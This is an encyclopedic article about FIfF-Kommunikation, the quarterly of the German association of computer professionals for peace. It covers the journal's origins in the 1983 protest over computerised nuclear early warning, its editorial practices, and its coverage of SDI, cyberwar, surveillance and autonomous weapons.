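# FIfF-Kommunikation: the quarterly journal of the Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden

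## How the journal began and how an issue is made

*FIfF-Kommunikation* is a German-language quarterly about computing and its effects on society. War and state surveillance are its oldest subjects. The publisher is the Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF), an association of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility with its office in Bremen. In the journal's fourth issue of 2020, FIfF put its membership at about 700 people who teach, research, develop or use information technology. Membership includes the journal, and volunteers do much of the work on it.

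### A complaint about computers and nuclear war

FIfF grew out of the West German protests of 1983 against NATO's plan to station nuclear medium-range missiles in Western Europe. Doctors, teachers, psychologists and natural scientists were already forming peace groups by profession. Computer scientists worried that, because a missile's flight would last only minutes, NATO would have to rely on computers to recognise an attack and prepare the response. Several thousand IT specialists signed a declaration warning of "programmed nuclear war", and in 1983 five professors of computing, physics and law took the matter to the Federal Constitutional Court.

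FIfF's present chair, Stefan Hügel (2012), retold their case in *Atomkrieg aus Versehen* ("nuclear war by accident"), using a press release from the time. The five were Wolfgang Däubler, Wolfgang Gebhardt, Klaus Haefner, Wilhelm Steinmüller and Jörg Siekmann. They said West Germany was helping to run an early-warning and decision system designed to answer a Soviet first strike while the missiles were still in the air. They argued that a fault in that system could make NATO respond to an attack that did not exist, and that the Warsaw Pact would then fire back, with its warheads falling on Germany. The professors cited known errors at NORAD, the North American warning system, as a sign that such a fault was likely. They therefore accused the government of violating their right to life, as well as their dignity and liberty.

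In October 1984 they added more evidence, some of it about people rather than machines. A German defence minister had recently failed to notice false statements in a report on one of his generals, although senior officers had checked it. They suggested that a warning system could mislead an American president in the same way. They also cited faulty military circuits from Texas Instruments and records showing that false alarms reached the middle level of decision-making almost every day.

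The court declined to hear the case, but it did not rule that the computers were reliable. The judges held that a danger can count as a breach of basic rights only if a court can say something definite about its size and probability. Here both depended largely on a foreign state's decisions in world politics. Hügel concludes that people should act politically in such matters rather than rely on courts.

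By then the professors had also fallen out with the board of the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), the German computing society. They wanted to inform the society's members about their complaint through an insert in its magazine, *Informatik-Spektrum*, a usual way of reaching them, but the board refused to distribute it. Some computer scientists saw this as censorship. Hans-Jörg Kreowski, a theoretical computer scientist in Bremen and a founding member of FIfF, recounts the dispute in his editorial for FIfF's anniversary issue, 2/2004, and calls the founding of FIfF one consequence.

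This is one side's account. Kreowski wrote it twenty years later as chair of the association that the quarrel helped to create, and does not report the board's reasons. Its decision may have been censorship, or a learned society's ordinary reluctance to post material for a lawsuit. *Informatik-Spektrum* still covered the subject in its 1987 volume, which included an article on computerised early warning by Siekmann, one of the five complainants, and Karl Bläsius, as well as David Parnas's explanation of why he had left an advisory panel for the American missile-defence programme. Relations with at least part of the society had improved by 1994, when Wolfgang Coy, speaker of one of its divisions, encouraged FIfF at FIfF's annual conference to remain a political watchdog.

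About 250 people met at the University of Bonn on 2 June 1984 to found the association. *Das Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF) e.V* (Streibl, 2009) gives this date, as does a conference leaflet that FIfF issued in 1988. Kreowski places the meeting in autumn, which must be a slip, because the first newsletter came out in August and already contained his own report on the founding. The association's model was Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an American association that dissolved in 2013. Two CPSR members, Alan Borning and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, attended the meeting.

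### From newsletter to journal

That newsletter of August 1984 was called *Rundbrief* (circular). A team in Kaiserslautern produced it in a small A5 format until the end of 1987. A group in Munich then took it on and renamed it *FIfF-Kommunikation*. According to Streibl, who has long helped edit the journal, a team based mainly in Paderborn took over in 1995, and the work later spread across several cities.

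The July 1988 issue of FIfF-Kommunikation, the second under the new name, had 26 pages and cost 1.50 marks. The editors still described it as a *Mitteilungsblatt*, a members' bulletin. They asked for articles on floppy disks and held one of their meetings on a train to Salzburg, where they were going to hear Weizenbaum speak. They printed 1,200 copies. Later issues were longer, with 56 pages in June 2004 and 68 in March 2026, but the print run listed in the March 2026 issue was also 1,200, which does not suggest a mass readership.

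In June 2004, the cover still had the association's full name below the title. On the cover of *40 Jahre FIfF* (2024), that line was *Zeitschrift für Informatik und Gesellschaft* ("journal for computing and society"). "Informatik und Gesellschaft" is also the name of an academic field that some German universities had included in their computing degrees by the mid-1990s. The newer line therefore presents the publication more as a journal in that field than as the association's paper, although its legal relation to the association has not changed.

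Volumes are numbered from 1984, so the July 1988 issue is in volume 5, the June 2004 issue in volume 21 and the June 2024 issue in volume 41. The volume number 44 on the cover of issue 1/2026 is a misprint for 43.

### Issue 1/2026 from front to back

FIfF-Kommunikation's *Digitaler Humanismus für eine techno-öko-soziale Transformation der Weltgesellschaft* (2026), the first issue of that year, takes its title from FIfF's conference the previous autumn. Hügel opens it with an editorial that introduces the articles one by one. On the next page he writes as chair in "Der Brief", a regular letter to the members. This one is a political column about international law and double standards. It moves from the attack on Iran and the registration of young Germans for military service to the Epstein files and Peter Thiel's views on the Antichrist. Most of its eighteen notes cite news stories, and three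 cite Wikipedia. Hügel took some passages from an editorial he had written for the bulletin of the Humanistische Union, a civil-liberties group.

The Forum section follows, a place for texts outside the main theme. In this issue it holds four very different pieces:

- an obituary of Hubert Biskup, who had sat on FIfF's board and looked after the journal's column on the regional groups for years
- an essay by a schoolteacher, Markus Reinisch, on artificial intelligence as a story of progress
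- an argument against rearmament by Heinz Bierbaum, a politician of the party Die Linke
- a first-person report in English by Sophia Robyn Merchant, an eighteen-year-old programmer

The *Schwerpunkt*, or themed section, fills pages 14 to 52 and has its own editor. For this issue it was Wolfgang Hofkirchner, whose Vienna institute held the conference with FIfF from 21 to 23 November 2025. Fifty-nine people attended in person and four took part online. Hofkirchner had led the organising team, and he collected nine articles from the talks and workshops, along with an introduction that explains the programme. The issue appeared in March, four months after the conference, and made most of it available to many times more people than had attended in person.

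FIfF has repeatedly published its conference papers as an issue of the journal. The cover of the first issue of 2016 was the logo of the 2015 conference, and the cover of the second issue of 2019 came from the poster of the 2018 conference. In the 1980s FIfF published the papers as books instead, one from its 1986 meeting in Berlin and another from its 1987 meeting in Munich. The present method is quicker and guarantees a full issue each year, but it makes a quarter of the journal's output depend on whom FIfF and its partners invited to speak.

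The prizes follow the *Schwerpunkt*. FIfF gave its Weizenbaum medal to Dietrich Meyer-Ebrecht for many years of work in the association, and the issue contains the speech in his honour and his thanks. Two student prizes went to Jeanette Kollien, for a thesis on sustainable communication platforms, and to Ting-Chun Liu, for an art project on the heat that computers give off when they generate images. Both students also summarise their work in articles. In her speech for Liu, Britta Schinzel finds his aims and methods unclear in places and several of his terms poorly defined, then gives the jury's three reasons for choosing him.

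Page 67 contains the imprint and announcements of coming issues. The back page is the *SchlussFIfF*, which in 1988 was still spelled "Schluss-Pfiff", German for a referee's final whistle. The Munich editors used the page for a joke about telephone abbreviations that year, and in March 2026 it carried an apology.

### Who edits and who decides

The main editorial team has six members: Dagmar Boedicker, Hügel as coordinator, Sylvia Johnigk, Kreowski, Meyer-Ebrecht and Ingrid Schlagheck. They plan the year, fill the general part of each issue and support the changing editors of the *Schwerpunkt*. In the imprint, they describe the journal as the organ of FIfF and commit it to the association's political aims and values. They reserve the right to reject contributions "in exceptional cases", and signed articles express their authors' opinions. The last 2021 issue of FIfF-Kommunikation printed the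 same rule.

So the journal normally accepts submissions. The imprint has no mention of peer review, in which outside specialists judge a manuscript before a journal prints it. Many authors are professors and their articles have footnotes, but no referee has judged the arguments, so readers have to judge each one by the evidence given.

Largely the same people run the association and the journal. Hügel, FIfF's chair since 2009, coordinates the editing, is responsible for the content under press law and has six bylines in issue 1/2026. Kreowski was chair before him. Schlagheck manages FIfF's office. Meyer-Ebrecht, whose medal receives three pages of coverage, is one of the six editors. The overlap already existed in 1988, when the two editors responsible for the content, Christine Fischer and Hellmut Weber, both sat on the board.

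FIfF doesn't hide any of this, and a small association of volunteers would find it hard to arrange things otherwise. The journal is an excellent record of what FIfF's leading members thought at a given time, but a much weaker check on them, because nobody independent of the board decides whether to print a criticism of FIfF.

The journal has still printed criticism. In July 1988 Kreowski published a set of theses, declaring in the title that basic computing education for everyone is nonsense. In the next issue of FIfF-Kommunikation (1988) Haefner, one of the five complainants of 1983, replied that Kreowski had not seriously engaged with the purpose of such education. The July issue also contains a long letter from Gary Chapman, then head of CPSR, asking for a correction. FIfF members had proposed that authors mark their articles as not intended for military use, and the newsletter had reported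 that Chapman would not even let CPSR's annual meeting discuss the idea. Chapman answered that the meeting never voted on such proposals. He added that he did not want CPSR to be anti-militarist at all, because in the United States that would push it to the margins, and military officers were among the people it most needed to reach. FIfF's chair apologised for the error.

One case in issue 1/2026 shows how the editors work today. Merchant met a man from a magazine about artificial intelligence at a developers' congress in 2024. A year later he asked her to write three pages, unpaid, about learning to program with AI. He rejected her draft because it was not "a success story" and lacked the lessons she was supposed to have drawn from the congress. She then offered it to FIfF, and Hügel accepted it because he found it exciting and thought the incident showed how people were feeding a hype.

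Merchant is the only source for the story, since she does not name the magazine and nobody from it replies. If it happened as she tells it, the magazine chose its texts by their message. Hügel's second reason comes close to doing the same, but in favor of the opposite message. His editorial quotes the passage where she cannot understand the code the AI has given her, but omits her conclusion that AI served her well once she treated it as an instructor. The editors did print that conclusion, and her full text is more hopeful than the editorial suggests.

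The apology concerned Teckids, a group that campaigns for children and young people to participate equally in the digital world. In issue 4/2025 the editors had reprinted a text by the group without stating that it was under the GNU General Public License, a free licence with conditions for reuse, and had left out a picture. After readers complained, Hügel blamed inattention and a misunderstanding. The picture then appeared on the back page with a second apology and the names of the three young people who had performed on stage.

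FIfF's own terms are stricter than those of Teckids. The editors usually agree to reprints but ask to be told first and to receive two copies. A notice at the end of the PDF reserves the file for the private use of members and subscribers and forbids others to offer it for download. Yet FIfF keeps whole issues and single articles on its website, where anyone can find them with an ordinary search and read them for free. In print, an issue costs 7 euros and a year's subscription costs 28 euros.

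### Neighbours and readers

The journal most closely related to *FIfF-Kommunikation* is *Wissenschaft und Frieden* ("science and peace"), a quarterly that FIfF publishes jointly with other professional peace organisations. A union of left-leaning academics initiated it in 1983 as an information service, and since 1992 it has been an interdisciplinary journal of peace research. An article on computers and war could appear in either journal. *FIfF-Kommunikation* serves a narrower professional group but covers a wider range of subjects, from data protection to working life. Its editors also advertise two other periodicals in the imprint, *DANA* on data protection and *vorgänge* on civil rights.

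Two authors wrote a reply to an article on ethics in *Informatik-Spektrum*, the society's magazine. In July 1988 the Munich editors hoped the magazine would print the reply, and promised to publish it themselves if it did not. For a time, CPSR was both a model and an audience for the newsletter. FIfF's chair concluded from Chapman's complaint, with some pleasure, that the Americans were reading the newsletter very closely.

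There is little evidence of other readers. FIfF had some 700 members in 2020, so a print run of 1,200 leaves perhaps 500 copies for subscribers, libraries and events. The citations that are easy to find come from people close to FIfF. Three of the fourteen notes in Reinisch's essay refer to earlier issues, and Streibl cites the journal in a volume for Kreowski's sixtieth birthday. When netzpolitik.org, a German news site on digital rights, interviewed Kreowski and his colleague Rainer Rehak for FIfF's fortieth anniversary, the interview was about the association and its campaigns against the military use of computing rather than the journal.

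## From nuclear early warning to surveillance after 2001, 1984 to 2010

In 2011 and 2012 the editors reprinted several texts from FIfF's early years under the heading *Retrospektive*. The reprints on computing and war show what people in and around the association were arguing during the Cold War. By 2004, when FIfF turned twenty, a single issue could range from American army manuals to degree courses for women.

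### Kreowski's talk of 1986

Kreowski (2011), in *Informatik und Militär*, begins with the end of a story set on some day between 1995 and 2005. A German broadcaster interrupts its programme for a report about the on-board computers of seven American battle stations. By the end of the report, Soviet missiles have missed their industrial targets by hundreds of miles and exploded in thinly populated desert. So far 317 people are dead, and the American president has apologised to the Soviet leader. A committee of inquiry later takes a thousand pages to describe a chain of unlucky circumstances, and recommends conferences on how to rule out human error in future.

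Kreowski gave the text as a talk at FIfF's 1986 conference in Berlin. It first appeared in the conference volume a year later, and the editors reprinted it in FIfF-Kommunikation (2011). The committee's recommendation is satire. In the rest of the talk, he argues that people forgive a familiar technology its failures, and nobody proposes giving up cars or planes because they crash. People are less tolerant of a new technology that politicians could still stop, so its advocates insist that it never fails and blame the people who operate it. His examples were the Challenger accident and Chernobyl, both from 1986.

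Kreowski thought computing and armament had depended on each other from the start. ENIAC, finished in 1945, was built to calculate ballistic tables, and in the 1950s the SAGE computers controlled an air-defence system. He traced even software engineering to the military's trouble with expensive, unreliable programs. The latest project was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Ronald Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Its software, estimated at ten million lines, would have to register thousands of launches, tell warheads from decoys and order the warheads destroyed. Specialists considered the required reliability impossible. Kreowski expected their warnings to change little, because the money would attract hundreds or even thousands of computer scientists anyway.

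He conceded that only a small share of computing was directly military. He called the rest *zivilitärisch*, a blend of "civil" and "military". Military projects such as the programming language Ada and packet-switched networks were no longer labelled military once civilians adopted them. This adoption gave the armed forces a supply of people who already knew the tools. The Pentagon also copied civilian projects, such as Japan's "fifth generation" computer, and could buy the civilian results if its own versions failed. Researchers discussed robotics, image processing or reliability without mentioning weapons, although the military would almost certainly be the first to use any breakthrough.

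That last point is too broad. Nearly every program needs to be reliable, so if military usefulness taints a subject, hardly any peaceful computing is left. Kreowski ended by asking his colleagues to work out the "utopia" of a disarmed computing whose results would be useless in war. He thought the surest way to achieve it was to remove the economic and social conditions that make wars possible, but that until then computer scientists could start with their own choice of topics. He named no topic that would meet this standard. Kreowski (2012) makes the accusation more bluntly in *Neue Militärtechnik*, another reprint, this time of a 1985 text, writing that computing had overtaken physics as "court supplier" of ideas for destruction. He also admits there that he is a layman in military matters.

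In FIfF's anniversary issue of June 2004, member Hubert Biskup recalled working in aerospace when SDI left many engineers facing work on a military project. FIfF held meetings against SDI, he wrote, but could not guarantee anyone a job. In the same issue, Peter Ansorge, another member, described the quarrel over a thesis on computing and armament proposed at Dortmund. Its opponents called the subject unscientific and kept repeating that technology is neutral, like a knife that also cuts bread. The thesis went ahead after several months' delay.

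The argument from computer error sounded technical, which gave it an advantage over a general plea for peace. Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski, then a professor of information processing in East Berlin, represented East Germany on a committee of IFIP, the international federation of computing societies. In the anniversary issue he recalls that IFIP's leadership asked the committee for a statement on the arms race, then repeatedly returned the drafts as too political. Christiane Floyd, FIfF's first chair, brought him David Parnas's objection to SDI from across the Berlin Wall. Parnas argued that nobody could test such software adequately, so it made accidental war more likely. Fuchs-Kittowski writes that he and his colleagues used this idea in resolutions of December 1983 and January 1985. The order of events can't be quite right, because Parnas left the SDI advisory panel only in mid-1985.

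Fuchs-Kittowski also makes the larger claim that a speech by Joseph Weizenbaum was among the small steps that ended the Cold War peacefully, though he calls its contribution tiny. The pastor Peter Zimmermann heard Weizenbaum speak against the arms race in Boston in 1979, and in October 1989 he joined five others in the Leipzig appeal for calm and dialogue. The only evidence for the claim is the speech's effect on this one signatory of the six.

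### Viruses as weapons

Parnas and Kreowski worried about accidents, but FIfF also took up deliberate attacks on computers. FIfF-Kommunikation's *Dialektik der Informationssicherheit* (2012) reprinted two older texts under the heading "viruses as a means of cyberwar". One, by FIfF itself, has as its title a question about whether computer viruses are a weapon of the future. The other, by Ingo Ruhmann, is about KGB hackers and CIA viruses.

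By the time of the reprint, the answer to FIfF's question was yes. Lecture slides from Universität Hamburg (2013) describe how the Stuxnet program used previously unknown security flaws and stolen certificates to spread across several kinds of system until it reached the Siemens controllers that run industrial machinery. It checked their configuration and, only if it had found the right plant, changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke. The slides attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, based on a *New York Times* report from June 2012. Its makers needed exact knowledge of the plant, which makes it a costly weapon for one target rather than one to release indiscriminately against an enemy.

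Governments were slower to use such weapons openly. Taiwan's military was already rehearsing virus attacks in 2000. In the spring of 2011, American planners reportedly considered breaking into Libya's communications networks to disrupt its air-defence radar, according to a 2012 article in FIfF-Kommunikation. The article quotes James Andrew Lewis, of a Washington research institute, as saying that the United States did not want to be the first to use such means officially.

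### Bernhardt and Ruhmann on twenty years of armament

Ruhmann and Ute Bernhardt, a former managing director of FIfF, reviewed the whole subject for FIfF's anniversary issue. Their account begins well before 1984. Britain and the United States kept the wartime code-breaking computer Colossus secret until the early 1970s, so the military origins of computing were hard to see. (They connect Colossus with Alan Turing and the Enigma cipher, but Tommy Flowers designed it to break a different German cipher.) In 1967 American forces in Vietnam began using sensors that detected movement along the Ho Chi Minh Trail and radioed the data to a control centre, where computers turned it into settings for autopilots and bombsights. Aircraft arrived within minutes, and the centre could release their bombs remotely.

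Many computer scientists then avoided military contracts and worked on graphical interfaces and small networked machines, which led to the personal computer. For a while the field looked independent, and by the early 1980s it did have a civilian market of its own. But American funding for computer science research doubled between 1980 and 1986, and the defence department supplied between 30 and almost 90 per cent of it in areas such as chip design, distributed computing and artificial intelligence. Kreowski's case is therefore stronger for university research than for the industry as a whole.

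Their most detailed example is cryptography. From 1975 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, claimed sole authority over research grants in the field. In 1978 it tried to keep foreigners away from conferences, stop publications and have patents declared secret. It also proposed to treat cryptographic research as "born secret", a category from nuclear weapons work under which every result would be classified until the NSA released it. Most American universities ban secret research, so this would have ended civilian work on encryption. The NSA's director also wanted censorship rules for networks, chips, programming languages and supercomputers. The Pentagon retreated by the end of the 1980s, after pressure from the National Academy of Sciences, the threat of a constitutional lawsuit and a boycott of its contracts by researchers, whose own freedom to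 publish was at stake.

Bernhardt and Ruhmann see the Gulf War of 1991 as the turning point, because after the television pictures of precision weapons nobody could deny the connection between computing and war. American planners then developed "information warfare", which meant controlling what an enemy knows and destroying its command systems. The US Army's 1996 manual lists means ranging from influencing the media to setting off a nuclear explosion for its electromagnetic pulse. Bernhardt and Ruhmann point out that these means, arranged by intensity, form a ladder of escalation that starts before any armed conflict. Russia, China, India and Taiwan were working on their own versions, and the German armed forces had moved from protecting against such attacks to planning operations.

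American documents described a possible attacker as anyone with the capability, technology, opportunity and intent to do harm. Bernhardt and Ruhmann conclude that every internet user had become a potential enemy, but this overlooks intent, which most users lack. They have better support for their point that the documents also count news media and non-governmental organisations among the participants. They also write that events had confirmed their 1991 prediction that computers would make wars look winnable and so more likely, but they don't say which wars they mean or how they would separate this cause from others.

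### Security and freedom after September 2001

The review ends by arguing that in the "war on terror" states turned methods meant for foreign enemies on their own populations. Markus M. Müller, who taught at the universities of Erlangen-Nuremberg and Stuttgart, asks in the same issue why so few people resisted. He thinks politicians' usual talk of a balance between security and freedom hides a conflict that security is bound to win, at least in a crisis. In his account, ministries keep measures ready that would normally face hard questions, and introduce them after an attack, when fear has removed the resistance. He sees the same pattern in Germany from the 1970s to the security packages of the interior minister, Otto Schily.

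Müller's explanation comes from economics. Civil liberties are a public good, so everyone benefits from their defence, including people who do nothing for it. Civil rights groups stay weak because they can appeal only to people's convictions, while a trade union or a farmers' association can mobilise members for gains that go mainly to them.

Constitutional courts should make up for this, but Müller finds that they tend to fail when governments press hardest. The US Supreme Court did little to protect free speech and association during the Civil War, the two world wars and the McCarthy years. Its ruling against school segregation, and the German court's recognition in the early 1980s of a right to control one's own data, came in calmer times. Müller puts some hope in foreign criticism, because governments care about their reputation, and he cites the partial relaxation of the rules at Guantánamo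 Bay. He admits that nobody had yet studied whether such pressure works on democracies. He also takes comfort that fear fades, noting that President Bush's approval ratings fell back as concern about civil liberties returned.

On the back page of the same issue, Marie-Theres Tinnefeld, a specialist in data protection law, welcomes the German Constitutional Court's ruling of 3 March 2004 on bugging homes, which put a core of private life out of reach of state eavesdropping. The ruling appears to be a counterexample to Müller's account, which would lead one to expect a timid court two and a half years after the attacks on New York and Washington. Müller does not discuss the ruling, though he mentions the Madrid bombings, which took place eight days after it.

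The ruling only partly refutes Müller. The first complaint and the rules it attacked both dated from 1998, before the laws that parliament rushed through after September 2001. The judges took more than five years, and they left bugging lawful within tighter limits. They showed that a court can defend privacy in an anxious period, but not that it can stop a new measure while the fear is fresh, which Müller doubts. The same court's refusal to hear the professors' complaint about nuclear early warning, at the height of the missile dispute, fits his view better.

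People also gave up privacy without any law requiring them to. Hellmut Weber, one of the two responsible editors in 1988, admits in the anniversary issue that he now pays by card and makes many of his calls by mobile phone, although he knows that this leaves data whose use he cannot follow. Marsha Woodbury, a former chair of CPSR, describes her department's move into an 80-million-dollar building at the University of Illinois. She exchanged her metal keys for a card and only later learned that the electronic locks could help others to locate her. The head of department told a newspaper that this was no invasion of privacy if people gave permission, but nobody had asked Woodbury for hers.

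### Weizenbaum, work and the universities

Weizenbaum, who sat on FIfF's board in 2004, gave Dagmar Boedicker an email interview for the anniversary issue. It is mostly about ELIZA, the program he wrote at MIT around 1965 to converse in ordinary language. He had it imitate a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can answer with something almost irrelevant and the patient will take it for deep insight. Many users, including psychiatrists, believed the program understood them, even though they knew what it was. So many people played with it that the shared computer became unusable for hours, and MIT asked him to hide it.

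Boedicker asks Weizenbaum what he had wanted to show people with ELIZA. He answers that he hadn't wanted to show anything and just thought such conversations should be possible. He later concluded that listeners give a message its meaning by drawing on their whole life history, and that information arises only in human brains. ELIZA is good evidence that people read understanding into a machine, but one simple program does not show what every later machine would be able to do.

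Peter Brödner, an engineer who studied work and technology, applies a similar idea to offices and factories. He argues that computers contain only signals, which become meaningful signs when people interpret them in their work. He uses this to explain why productivity in services had stagnated since 1972, even though American investment in information technology rose from about 20 billion dollars a year in 1975 to 220 billion in 1990. Studies of single firms found gains where managers also decentralised decisions and trained their staff, and reorganising and training could cost four times as much as the hardware and software. Brödner also reports that years of research had found no measurable effect of computers on employment, though this finding covers only the decades before he wrote.

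Boedicker drew her own evidence about work from twelve long-standing members around Munich, whom she had asked for short contributions. One was closing his company, another was fighting dismissal, and a third had no time. FIfF had not grown in twenty years, which she blamed on more intense work and global competition.

Arno Rolf, a professor in Hamburg, worried that the new six-semester bachelor's degrees might squeeze out the teaching of "Informatik und Gesellschaft". He pointed to private universities that were adding general education because employers wanted it. St. Gallen reserved a quarter of its business and law degrees for subjects such as history and philosophy. He argued that state universities already had all these disciplines and could also teach them for the sake of independent judgment. He told his own field to form ties with the humanities and stop doing the work of software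 ergonomists.

Veronika Oechtering, who ran a centre for women in science and technology in Bremen, argued for women-only courses. After three years, one such course in energy management at Bielefeld had more women than all the electrical engineering courses at other German universities of applied sciences combined. She admitted that the many small schemes of the 1990s had barely changed the overall share of women, and that few had received money for a proper evaluation.

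The following issue, FIfF-Kommunikation (2004), focused on Europe, with articles on decision-making in Brussels and information technology in the Czech Republic, and a complaint that Germany lagged behind other countries on freedom of information. The second issue of 2005, FIfF-Kommunikation (2005), returned to the theme of armament. Bernhardt and Ruhmann wrote the editorial, and Bernhardt contributed an article on European security research.

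FIfF's 2008 conference in Aachen supplied the material for the FIfF-Kommunikation issue *Krieg und Frieden* (2009). In it, the physicist Jürgen Altmann describes how weapons became more accurate. Inertial navigation had reduced the average error of an intercontinental missile to less than 100 metres over a range of 10,000 kilometres. Cruise missiles corrected their course by comparing terrain heights, and later terrain images, with stored data. Satellite navigation followed, and by the time of the article developers were working on automatic target recognition.

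## Killer robots, cyberwar and state surveillance, 2011 to 2018

FIfF-Kommunikation's last issue of 2011, *Killerroboter, Cyberwar & Co*, focuses on weapons that might one day pick their own targets. It also covers attacks on computer networks and a spying program that German authorities had been using. A working group with the same title at FIfF's conference that November was so full that it nearly had to close.

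### Can a program obey the law of war?

Kreowski asks in the title of his article whether killer robots belong before a court martial. When he wrote it, the United States was using drones to hunt members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban along the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan. People in a control centre in Nevada still gave each order to fire. American defence planners, planning as far ahead as 2036, wanted to replace many of their weapons with largely autonomous unmanned ones. Kreowski expected that armed drones would soon fire without a specific order.

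His argument starts from the Hague and Geneva rules, which forbid attacks on civilians and require an attacker to protect the defenceless and spare cultural property. Anyone who fires must therefore be able to tell such people and places from military targets.

Kreowski then explains that a machine decides by running a program that people wrote, and that unless something breaks, it computes only what they put in. So the question is whether anybody could write a program that complies with the law of war. Kreowski, a theoretical computer scientist, answers with the limits of computation. Some problems can't be solved by any program, others would take a program longer than anyone could wait, and there is almost never a proof that a program does exactly what it should. He writes that any of these limits could apply to a program for ethical behaviour.

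His last premise is that the rules exist only in ordinary language, allow more than one reading and don't tell a soldier step by step what to do. He therefore thinks it hopeless to turn them into code. He concludes that an autonomous weapon, like a landmine, cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and that using one would almost inevitably be a war crime. He argues that states should ban such weapons, as they have banned biological and chemical ones. Kreowski thinks the commander who uses the robot belongs in court, not the robot itself. He doesn't clear the developers of blame either, because they know what they are doing.

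The theory of computation supports this conclusion less than Kreowski suggests. Software in aircraft and trains is subject to the same theoretical limits, and engineers cope by restricting it to situations they can test. Designers could likewise make a weapon hold fire unless a few narrow conditions were met, so it would not need to compute ethics in general. The premise about wording is much stronger. Whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a farmer or someone about to surrender depends on the situation, and a programmer would have to decide months or years in advance.

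Kreowski draws the opposing view from Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who had written a book on governing lethal behaviour in autonomous robots. Arkin held that machine ethics was possible and desirable. In his view, robots never panic, and they can assess an order and refuse it whatever the consequences. On this argument, robots should be compared with human soldiers, who also break the law of war, often out of fear. If machines broke it less often, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

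Kreowski replies that such promises bring in huge research grants, and that an artificial conscience is above all artificial. Neither point refutes Arkin, because a machine could follow a rule without having a conscience. Kreowski's premises support a better reply, which is that calm helps only if the robot identifies its target correctly. A calm robot that mistakes a farmer for a fighter will kill him, just as a frightened soldier would. The robot could also reliably refuse unlawful orders only if its programmer had interpreted the law correctly.

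Tests should settle whether machines can recognise people well enough, but Kreowski cites none, and his unqualified "no" covers all future machines. His remark that the cognitive abilities of machines were extremely narrow is now badly out of date. He also writes that drone strikes had killed far more civilians than fighters, but offers only a few news headlines as evidence.

### Civil airspace and a Fraunhofer institute

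Two other articles in the issue are based on documents rather than principles. Eric Töpfer, a political scientist who worked for the British civil-liberties group Statewatch, describes how manufacturers tried to open Europe's civil airspace to drones. American military drones flew 12,500 hours in 2001 and more than 560,000 in 2010. Armed forces still bought too few to cover the high development costs, and civilian customers would have brought the price down. But safety rules allowed drones outside military zones only as exceptions.

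Töpfer traces the funding and committee memberships behind work on civilian drones. Between 2001 and 2005, the European Commission gave almost five million euros to two projects on civilian uses of drones, both led by the arms company Israel Aircraft Industries. The drone industry's association, later called UVS International, had about 270 members in 36 countries, including 109 "honorary members", mostly from armed forces, defence ministries and aviation authorities. Its president wrote that these honorary members allowed exchanges "beyond official channels".

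In 2002 the association persuaded two European aviation bodies to set up a task force on rules for drones, and the same president became its secretary. Industry held more than half of the roughly forty seats, including five for the aerospace group EADS. Regulators were still using the task force's 2004 report when Töpfer wrote. By then the European Defence Agency also had a plan to let military and civilian drones fly across European borders by 2015 and a 50-million-euro project on avoiding mid-air collisions.

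This is good evidence that the lobby had access to officials, but weaker evidence that it got what it wanted. The European aviation safety agency had promised proposals for certifying drones by 2006, then gave up because the matter needed a political decision. An expert group announced in 2010 was never formed, and Töpfer himself thought a breakthrough unlikely in the near future. Some industry involvement was also to be expected, since regulators have to talk to manufacturers when they write safety rules for a new aircraft. It is more worrying that, by his account, the lobby's president kept the task force's minutes and officials who would later assess the drones belonged to the manufacturers' association.

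Otto Reger, a peace campaigner and online editor, wrote about the Fraunhofer Institute of Optronics, System Technologies and Image Exploitation (IOSB) in Karlsruhe and Ettlingen. The institute had about 500 staff, 100 of them students, and a budget of almost 42 million euros for 2010. Its civilian work included detecting poisons in drinking water. For the German armed forces it had developed software that evaluates pictures from the LUNA reconnaissance drone, and a program called RecceMan that helps analysts identify objects in aerial photographs. Another group worked for an army technical centre in Koblenz on laser radar meant to help guided missiles find, follow and approach their targets. Altmann had mentioned in the journal in 2009 that developers were working on automatic target recognition, and the IOSB had a contract for such work.

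Most of Reger's facts come from the institute's annual reports and a defence ministry publication, so the institute could hardly dispute them. He notes that the institute never uses the words "war", "death" and "destruction" in its texts, and that it describes a bomb hitting its target as improved "accuracy of effect". He also shows the institute's close ties to its customers. Diehl BGT Defence, EADS and the defence ministry all had people on its advisory board. Its Karlsruhe director also held a university chair there.

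In his subtitle, Reger accuses the institute of contributing to "more efficient killing". The missile work fits that description, but much of the other work consists of finding and displaying things, which can also protect soldiers or prevent a mistaken attack. Reger doesn't say what share of the budget was military. One surveillance system suited both army patrol vehicles and railway stations. Kreowski had called this kind of overlap between civilian and military use *zivilitärisch* in 1986.

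### Would dependence restrain an attacker?

Ruhmann begins his article on cyberwar by admitting that, for years, many security experts had thought the threat seemed smaller the more closely they examined it. They changed their minds after attacks on Estonia's networks in 2007, on Georgia's during its war with Russia in 2008, and on Iran's nuclear programme with Stuxnet. An American research group, the US Cyber Consequences Unit, found that civilians had carried out the attacks on Georgia without direct help from Russian authorities, but had known of the military operations in advance. For Ruhmann, the most important result was that investigators could now reconstruct a network attack much as military observers reconstruct a conventional one.

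Ruhmann thought the danger came from armies and secret services rather than from "cyberterrorists", a term he considered useless for analysis. Armed forces were connecting more of their networks to the internet and relied on civilian systems for supplies and organisation. Stuxnet had shown that even isolated industrial plants could be hit if they happened to use the same type of computer as a strategic target. Jamming an enemy's radar does limited damage, but he saw no such limit for viruses and network attacks. He therefore thought it sensible for all sides to avoid the damage and come to an agreement.

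Ruhmann doesn't quite say that an attack might also harm the attacker, though this follows easily from the fact that networks are shared. FIfF's working group on armament and computing was more direct in June 2013, warning that once "combat viruses" are released, hardly anyone can control which systems they damage. Stuxnet fits neither argument well because it had a single target, and a state capable of such precision has less to fear from its own weapon.

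The risk is also uneven. Ruhmann himself points out that the United States faced several states that had the skill to attack networks but relied less on them at home. These states had the least reason to hold back.

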